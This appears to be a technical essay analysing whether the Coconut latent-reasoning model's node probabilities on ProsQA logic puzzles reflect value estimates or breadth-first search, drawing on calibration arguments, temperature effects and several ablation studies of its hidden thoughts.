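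Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the good results arise because pretraining finds improvements that are easy to learn. Suppose a model's largest group has 70% of the probability on certain questions but is right on only 60% of them. The model could lower its loss by reducing the probability of every wording in that group, so pretraining should find this change if it is easy to learn. But the change has to start at the first token, so the model must be able to estimate how likely it is to reach each answer before it has written anything. To test this, they trained small add-ons to predict a model's own distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated. The argument is partly conjecture, since they prove some of its steps only in weaker forms.

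By the same argument, chain-of-thought reasoning should hurt calibration, because the model works through a problem in writing and cannot know its answer in advance. Experiments on mathematics problems were consistent with this. Base models were calibrated when they answered at once but underconfident when they reasoned first. Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on harder problems, so using a single temperature T for both would have worsened calibration on one of them.

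The underconfidence arose because the most common answer on GSM8K was almost always right but often had only a modest share of the samples. Suppose its share is 60%. Then 0.6 is much too low as an estimate of the chance that the most common answer is right. But if that answer is right, 0.6 is exactly the chance that one more sample will be right, which is the value of the question for a reasoner who gets a single attempt. A success-probability claim therefore has to specify the event as well as the reasoner, since the same number can be badly calibrated for one event and accurate for another.

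These results also do not transfer directly from answers to steps. Nakkiran and colleagues' definition allows any grouping of responses, so one could group written solutions by their first step instead of their final answer. If a model were calibrated under that grouping, then in cases where it gives its most probable step a probability of 0.7, the reference solution would take that step 70% of the time. But matching the reference is not the same as being right for steps, as it is for final answers, because the reference solution takes only one of what may be several good steps. In Tom's puzzle, for example, it goes to brimpus rather than gerpus.

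## What do Coconut's probabilities show about its reasoning?

Hao and colleagues use three observations about ProsQA to support reading Coconut's probabilities as value estimates. The leading branch can change from one reasoning step to the next, which is a claim about order. The probabilities spread over more options after one hidden thought than after two, which is a claim about size. Nodes near the end of the graph get "more accurate and definitive" values, which is partly about each. Later studies found that Coconut's answers to these puzzles hardly changed when the hidden thoughts were removed or corrupted, so even a claim that holds at every temperature may not describe a search.

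### How Coconut learned the puzzles

A program generates each ProsQA puzzle by adding nodes to a graph one at a time and linking each new node to randomly chosen earlier ones. It keeps two families of nodes largely separate, so that one of the two possible answers descends from the named individual and the other does not. The shortest solution takes three to six steps, and 3.8 on average. Puzzles have an average of 1.6 solutions of this shortest length, but the training data contain only one per puzzle.

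Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 17,886 of these puzzles for 50 passes through the data. In the first five passes, the model wrote full solutions. Six more stages of five passes each followed, and each stage added one hidden thought and removed one written step. All the remaining passes were in the last stage, where the model wrote only the answer.

The figures for lempus and its rivals come from making this finished model write a sentence after a single thought, a format it had last been trained on at least 20 passes earlier. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that a Coconut model trained on arithmetic often lost the ability to write out the remaining steps after fewer thoughts than usual, and tended to give its final answer at once. Coconut did write out the rest of the Alex puzzle, so it had not lost this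 ability entirely, but a partial loss may have affected its probabilities.

### The leading branch changes

After one thought, lempus had the highest probability, at 0.33. After two, rorpus had the highest, at 0.87, and rorpus is a child of grimpus, not of lempus. Hao and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, which examines every node one step from the start, then every node two steps away, and so on. A greedy search would have chosen lempus and continued from there.

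This comparison uses only the top-ranked node at each step, but changing the token-level temperature can change the nodes' ranking, because each node's probability is a product of token probabilities. Rorpus still ranks first at every temperature below 1. Its product was 0.87, so every token in its name had a probability of at least 0.87 and was the most probable token at its position. Lowering the temperature makes the most probable token at each position more probable, which raises rorpus's product.

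The contrast with greedy search depends on lempus's lead of only 0.01 over grimpus. A lower temperature could put grimpus ahead, and the leader after two thoughts would then be a child of the leader after one, as in a greedy search.

The example contains some stronger evidence that the distribution changed between the two steps. Suppose the model had one fixed set of beliefs about which route the written solution would take, and that grimpus is rorpus's only parent among Alex's children. Then the probability of rorpus as the second node could not exceed the probability of grimpus as the first, which was 0.32, or 0.39 after renormalising over Alex's children. No sequence-level temperature would raise grimpus above one half, because lempus would stay ahead of it. Rorpus's probability of 0.87 therefore suggests that the second thought changed the model's beliefs about the route, or that the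 two sets of probabilities do not describe the same beliefs.

Hao and colleagues say that the pattern is general, but they do not count how often the leading branch changes. A researcher could count how often, across the 500 test puzzles, the leader after two thoughts is not a child of the leader after one. Repeating the count at several token-level temperatures, and without the puzzles whose top two candidates nearly tie, would show whether near ties account for all the changes.

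### Does Coconut explore in parallel at first?

For every test puzzle, Hao and colleagues calculated the total probability of the top candidate, the top two and the top three, then plotted how each total varied across the test set. The three curves lay well apart after one thought and closer together after two. Hao and colleagues infer that Coconut explores several routes in parallel at first and then focuses on fewer.

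The gap between the first two curves reflects the probability of the second-best candidate, and the gap between the next two reflects that of the third-best. Both gaps depend on the logit scale. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, doubling the logits shrinks the first gap from 0.245 to 0.117 and the second from 0.090 to 0.016. A larger logit scale at the second step would therefore bring the curves closer together even if the model evaluated the same options in the same way. This difference in scale is plausible because the model was trained to continue from one thought before it was trained to continue from two, and networks' predictions often become more confident as training continues.

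Scale alone can't explain the Alex puzzle. If each name counts as a single outcome, the logit scale would have to be about 62 times as large to raise lempus from 0.33 to 0.87. A researcher could test whether scale explains the pattern across the test set by using the ratio of log-probability gaps among the top three candidates, which doesn't depend on scale. For Alex's children after one thought, this ratio is ln(0.33 / 0.32) / ln(0.32 / 0.16) = 0.04. If the second step differed from the first only in scale, the ratio would have the same distribution across puzzles at both steps. The comparison should match puzzles by their number of candidates, since the curves for the top two and the top three are identical when there are only two candidates.

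A spread of probabilities can also come from the training data. Suppose a puzzle has two equally short solutions, with different first nodes but the same second node. A model that had solved the puzzle still couldn't predict which solution the data contain, so its best forecast would be 0.5 for each first node and 1 for the shared second node. These probabilities would look like parallel exploration followed by a decision, even though the model was never uncertain about the puzzle. Repeating the plot for puzzles with only one shortest solution would remove this ambiguity. If the first-step probabilities were still spread out, the spread would probably reflect uncertainty about the route itself.

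### Are values near the end of the graph more accurate?

Hao and colleagues suggest that hidden reasoning helps because it postpones decisions until they are easier. A node's height is its distance from the end of the graph, and nodes at low heights are easier to evaluate because they have fewer continuations left to consider. To test this explanation, they compared the probabilities of correct nodes, which can lead to the answer, and incorrect nodes, which cannot, at different heights. The probabilities of the two groups were more clearly separated at low heights.

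"More accurate" could mean that correct nodes rank above incorrect ones more often, which is an ordinal claim. "More definitive" means that the probabilities are closer to 0 and 1, which depends on the scale of the logits. A larger scale would separate correct nodes from incorrect ones more clearly without changing how the nodes rank.

The number of candidates also affects the averages. A model with no information about which candidates are correct would give each of two candidates 0.5 and each of five 0.2. If several candidates are correct, they share the probability, as gerpus and brimpus do in Tom's puzzle. One step later, from gerpus, only brimpus is correct, so it can have a probability of 1. The average for correct nodes would therefore rise towards the end of the graph even if the model separated correct from incorrect candidates equally well at every step.

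The paper also defines height in two ways. In the drawing of the Alex puzzle, height is the longest distance from a node to any leaf (a node with no outgoing links). In the analysis of the whole test set, it is the shortest such distance. Terpus has a height of 3 under the first definition, because of the route through gerpus and brimpus to the answer, but a height of 1 under the second, because it links directly to the leaf lorpus. The second definition therefore gives terpus the same height as brimpus, which is one step from the answer.

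The probabilities of leaves, the nodes with no links leading out of them, are also hard to interpret. The published figure is the probability that a node's name begins the next "every A is a B" sentence, and no such sentence in the puzzle begins with a leaf. A model that had only learned to copy statements from the puzzle would therefore give leaves a low probability without working out whether they lead to the answer. If sterpus is a leaf, this could explain its probability of 0.01.

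To test the ordinal part of the claim, a researcher could compute how often a correct node ranks above an incorrect one within each puzzle. The calculation should exclude leaves, use both definitions of height, and compare only contexts with the same numbers of correct and incorrect candidates. If the share of correctly ordered pairs still rose towards the end of the graph, and did so at several temperatures, the model would be better at ranking nodes there. If only the distance between the averages grew, a change in the scale of the probabilities could explain it.

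### Does Coconut need its hidden thoughts?

All these interpretations assume that the hidden thoughts help to solve the puzzle. Hao and colleagues published accuracy figures that already cast some doubt on this for ProsQA, though less for GSM8K:

| Method | ProsQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Write the full solution, then answer | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Train on answers only | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |
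| Coconut's stages with no hidden thoughts | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Coconut's stages with a fixed "pause" token instead of thoughts | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Hidden thoughts without the stages | 76.1% | 14.4% |

On ProsQA, gradually removing the written steps during training raised accuracy to 95.5% without any hidden thoughts. Adding the thoughts raised it by at most 1.5 points more, and thoughts without the gradual schedule didn't improve it. On GSM8K, Coconut's thoughts added 12.5 points. Hao and colleagues conclude that computing capacity may not be the bottleneck in ProsQA's logic puzzles.

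They also found that ProsQA accuracy rose when they let the trained model use more thoughts. But each additional thought replaced a written sentence, so the model also had fewer chances to write down a link that does not exist. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, separated these two effects by ending the hidden phase early, after zero to five thoughts instead of six, and making the model answer immediately. On every ProsQA puzzle, their GPT-2 version of Coconut gave the same answer with no thoughts as with six. A model that reasoned in writing needed, on average, 92% of its steps to first reach its final answer. On arithmetic problems, Coconut needed 54% of its thoughts.

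Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked whether the thoughts changed the model's confidence without changing its answer. On ProsQA, the probability of the final answer was close to 1 however many thoughts the model had. They also replaced each of the six thoughts with the average thought at that position across many puzzles, which removed any information about the particular puzzle. This did not change accuracy on ProsQA, but it lowered the GPT-2 version's accuracy on arithmetic by 26 percentage points.

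In a further experiment, they trained models to answer in three ways on request, so that every way of answering had the benefit of the same training data:

| Dataset and model | Answer at once | Reason in writing | Use hidden thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA, GPT-2 | 94.2% | 88.2% | 94.2% |
| ProsQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8% | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| Arithmetic, GPT-2 | 22.4% | 41.3% | 22.1% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.2-1B | 29.2% | 59.4% | 30.1% |

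On ProsQA, hidden thoughts gave no advantage over answering immediately. This experiment is weaker evidence about the original Coconut than the other experiments are, because training a model to answer in three ways seems to change how it uses its hidden thoughts. On arithmetic, the GPT-2 model trained this way scored 22.1% with hidden thoughts, compared with 33.1% for an ordinary Coconut model.

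In a harsher test, Cui and colleagues added random noise, many times larger than the thoughts, just before the model answered. On ProsQA, a Llama version of Coconut scored 99.4% with or without the noise. A GPT-2 version scored 97.8% without noise, and the paper gives two figures for its accuracy with noise, 89.0% and 97.8%. A GPT-2 model that reasoned in writing fell from 81.0% to zero when they added the noise to its last reasoning token.

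*The Illusion of Superposition* reports that accuracy fell by at most 1.0 point without the thoughts, across four models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. GPT-2's accuracy stayed at 99.0%. The paper compared the probabilities each model gave to the two possible answers. The agreement among these studies matters because they trained their own models and disrupted the thoughts in different ways. They also measured which answer the model gave, so their results don't depend on how we interpret the size of a probability.

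### What does the most probable node represent?

If Coconut can answer without its thoughts, the thoughts might contain the answer rather than a set of open options. *The Illusion of Superposition* tested this by applying the output layer directly to the hidden state at each reasoning position. It measured the share of probability on the final answer, the correct next node, the wrong neighbours and all other nodes. In the fine-tuned GPT-2 version of Coconut, the final answer had the largest share from step 0 onwards. In a model that reasoned in writing, the correct next node had the largest share at first, and the final answer did only at the last step. The method can therefore detect step-by-step reasoning, but it detected none in Coconut.

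Dilgren and Wiegreffe go further and argue that the top candidate in Hao and colleagues' parallelism plot is the model's final answer. If so, the narrowing curves would show rising confidence in an answer Coconut had already reached. But the candidates Hao and colleagues define for the Alex puzzle can't be the final answer. They are Alex's children after one thought and his grandchildren after two, while the answer to a ProsQA puzzle is always at least three links away. The answer here is bompus, not lempus or rorpus.

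The two results probably come from different ways of reading the model. Making Coconut answer immediately, or decoding its hidden state directly, mostly produces the final answer, while making it continue a written solution produces the next node on a route. A model that has already found the answer could do both, because it learned in the early stages of training to write out solutions from the middle. Lempus's 0.33 would then predict the next sentence of the written solution, even though the model could already have answered the question.

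This weakens the claim that the thoughts carry out a search but does not refute the ordinal value reading. A model that has already computed the answer might accurately rank the next nodes by whether they lead to it. Testing the ordinal reading would still require comparing the ranks with reachability in each puzzle.

### How strong is the case against a hidden search?

Removing the thoughts shows that the model can answer without them, but not that it doesn't use them when they are present. The model might have two methods, one that uses the thoughts and one that works directly from the question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe accept that the model could perform some form of search when the thoughts are available, or while it processes the question. GPT-2 might follow several links of the graph within its 12 layers before the first thought begins.

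A small change in accuracy can also hide puzzles on which the thoughts do matter. *The Illusion of Superposition* found that Coconut answered 17 of the 500 test puzzles correctly with its thoughts and incorrectly without them. On these puzzles, the final answer had only about 25 to 35% of the probability in the hidden states, so it was not already fixed at the start. Examining such puzzles might reveal more about Coconut's search than averaging over the whole test set. But there are few of them, and selecting puzzles because removing the thoughts changed the answer will also include some on which the right and wrong answers were almost equally likely.

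The evidence that thoughts matter is stronger outside ProsQA. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one hidden thought at a time to zero. On GSM8K, this changed roughly 10 to 20% of answers or more in several of the models they tested, and some thoughts mattered much more than others. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. They also report that a model's output can favour an answer before its hidden states settle on it, so later thoughts may still affect the answer even when one can be decoded after the first thought. They did not test ProsQA, the source of the published node probabilities.

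### Models that do depend on their thoughts

*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), by Hanlin Zhu and colleagues, shows theoretically how a model could solve a graph puzzle by using hidden thoughts to search in parallel. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary, the first thought is the average of the vectors for all nodes within one step of the start, the second is the average for all nodes within two steps, and so on. Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model from scratch on a modified ProsQA, and its thoughts were more similar to the vectors of reachable nodes than to those of unreachable ones.

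But an average gives every reachable node the same weight, whether it leads to the answer or to a dead end. Such a thought encodes how far the search has progressed, but not how promising each option is. So even conclusive evidence that Coconut searches in parallel would not show that its probabilities are value estimates.

*The Illusion of Superposition* also trained small models from scratch, and they behaved very differently from the fine-tuned ones. In the two-layer models, the correct next node had the most probability on average at the intermediate steps, but its wrong neighbours still had a substantial share. This is closer to what the value reading predicts.

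Removing the thoughts also did much more damage. The table gives the results of the main runs and the averages of three runs with different random seeds:

| Layers | Main run, with thoughts | Main run, without | Three-run average, with thoughts | Three-run average, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5% | 13.8% | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 96.2% | 16.0% | 96.9% | 33.2% |
| 8 | 95.2% | 53.0% | 83.4% | 67.9% |
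| 12 | 91.2% | 34.1% | 71.7% | 54.4% |

The fall from 94.5% to 13.8% is larger than the three-run average, but the shallow models clearly depend on their thoughts. Part of the fall may come from their training. On a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 symbols, they learned to name the first node of the solution after one thought, the second after two, and so on, so the number of thoughts also indicates which node to name. Without thoughts, the models might name an early node instead of the answer, which would help explain why their accuracy fell well below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

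Pretraining may partly explain why the fine-tuned models behave differently. *The Illusion of Superposition* mixed the vectors of several tokens in equal parts and fed the mixture into Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model. By the last layers, the model's output had very low entropy, meaning it had nearly settled on one token. The same network with random weights kept a high entropy, and the tendency to settle on one token grew gradually during pretraining. Pretraining isn't the whole explanation, because the deeper models trained from scratch also relied less on their thoughts. At about 15 million total parameters, a model with two wide layers scored 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without, while one with twelve narrow layers scored 72.4% and 70.0%.

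Changing the training can also make a fine-tuned model depend on its thoughts. Cui and colleagues changed Coconut's curriculum for ProsQA in two ways. They mixed examples from earlier stages into later ones, and in the early stages they trained the model to predict only the next step instead of the whole remaining solution. With both changes, accuracy was 93.6%, and adding noise to the thoughts reduced it to 4.4%. With only one of the changes, accuracy under noise stayed above 93%. Guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%, so a score of 4.4% suggests that the noise also stopped the model from producing either answer, and that the fall exaggerates how much information the thoughts contained. Still, this model would be a better subject than the original Coconut for testing whether node probabilities track value, because its answers depend on its thoughts.

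### Counting continuations as a test of breadth-first search

Cui and colleagues also tested directly whether a hidden thought can hold several routes. They used GSM8K, where the GPT-2 version of Coconut relies on its thoughts, and modified the curriculum so that the model could still write out the remaining steps. After between one and five thoughts, they had the model finish the solution in words 100 times at T = 1 and counted the different next steps and final answers. For comparison, they took a model that reasons in writing, fixed its first one to five steps, and sampled the rest in the same way.

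| Steps already taken | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different next steps after hidden thoughts | 18.8 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 15.8 |
| Different next steps after written steps | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Different final answers after hidden thoughts | 28.4 | 25.5 | 21.8 | 17.7 | 15.8 |
| Different final answers after written steps | 9.3 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that hidden thoughts can encode more possibilities than written steps, but that the process is not a true breadth-first search, in which the number of possibilities should keep growing. The number instead declines, which they describe as implicit pruning.

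The decline is weaker evidence against Coconut's original interpretation than it appears. Hao and colleagues also propose that the model gradually eliminates wrong paths, which would eventually reduce the number of options. The number of different final answers would fall anyway, because a longer hidden phase leaves fewer written steps where random sampling can make the answers differ. The number of different next steps is more informative, and it rose slightly before falling.

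The counts also depend on temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 one answer has a probability of 0.90 and 100 others have 0.001 each. The expected number of different answers in 100 samples is about 10.5. At T = 0.5 it falls to about 1.01, although the ranking is the same. A count of 15 or 20 may therefore reflect a long tail of unlikely continuations rather than 15 or 20 serious candidates.

Accuracy suggests that much of the variety was of little use. At least one of the 100 answers was correct on 69.1% of problems after five hidden thoughts, compared with 44.1% after five written steps. But the most common answer was correct on only 39.4% of problems after hidden thoughts, compared with 43.6% after written steps. Producing more different answers raises the chance that one of them is right, even if the model is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. If the probabilities were good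 estimates of value, we would expect the additional options to help make the right answer the most common one.

### A stable ranking of the wrong thing

Even if Coconut ranked the same nodes first at every temperature, the ranking might only reflect how often the puzzle mentions each node. On some datasets, such a ranking would look like a perfect ranking by value.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that every puzzle in PrOntoQA, an older set of logic puzzles like ProsQA but with fewer distracting branches, can be solved by always moving to the child that has the most children of its own. In one puzzle, Max is both a vumpus and a lorpus. Vumpus has two children and lorpus has one, so the rule gives vumpus, which is correct. Because each link is a statement in the puzzle, a model can apply this rule by counting how often each name occurs. A model that used these counts as its logits would produce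 the same ranking at every temperature and always put the correct next node first, without checking whether any node leads to the answer.

The edits suggested earlier for Tom's puzzle change a node's value. To separate the effect of value from that of mentions, a researcher could also attach several new dead ends to a node that does not lead to the answer. This adds mentions and children but leaves the node's value at zero. If the node's rank rises, the model's probabilities depend at least partly on the number of mentions or children. If its rank stays low across many such edits, while nodes that reach the answer stay near the top, the ranking is more likely to reflect value.
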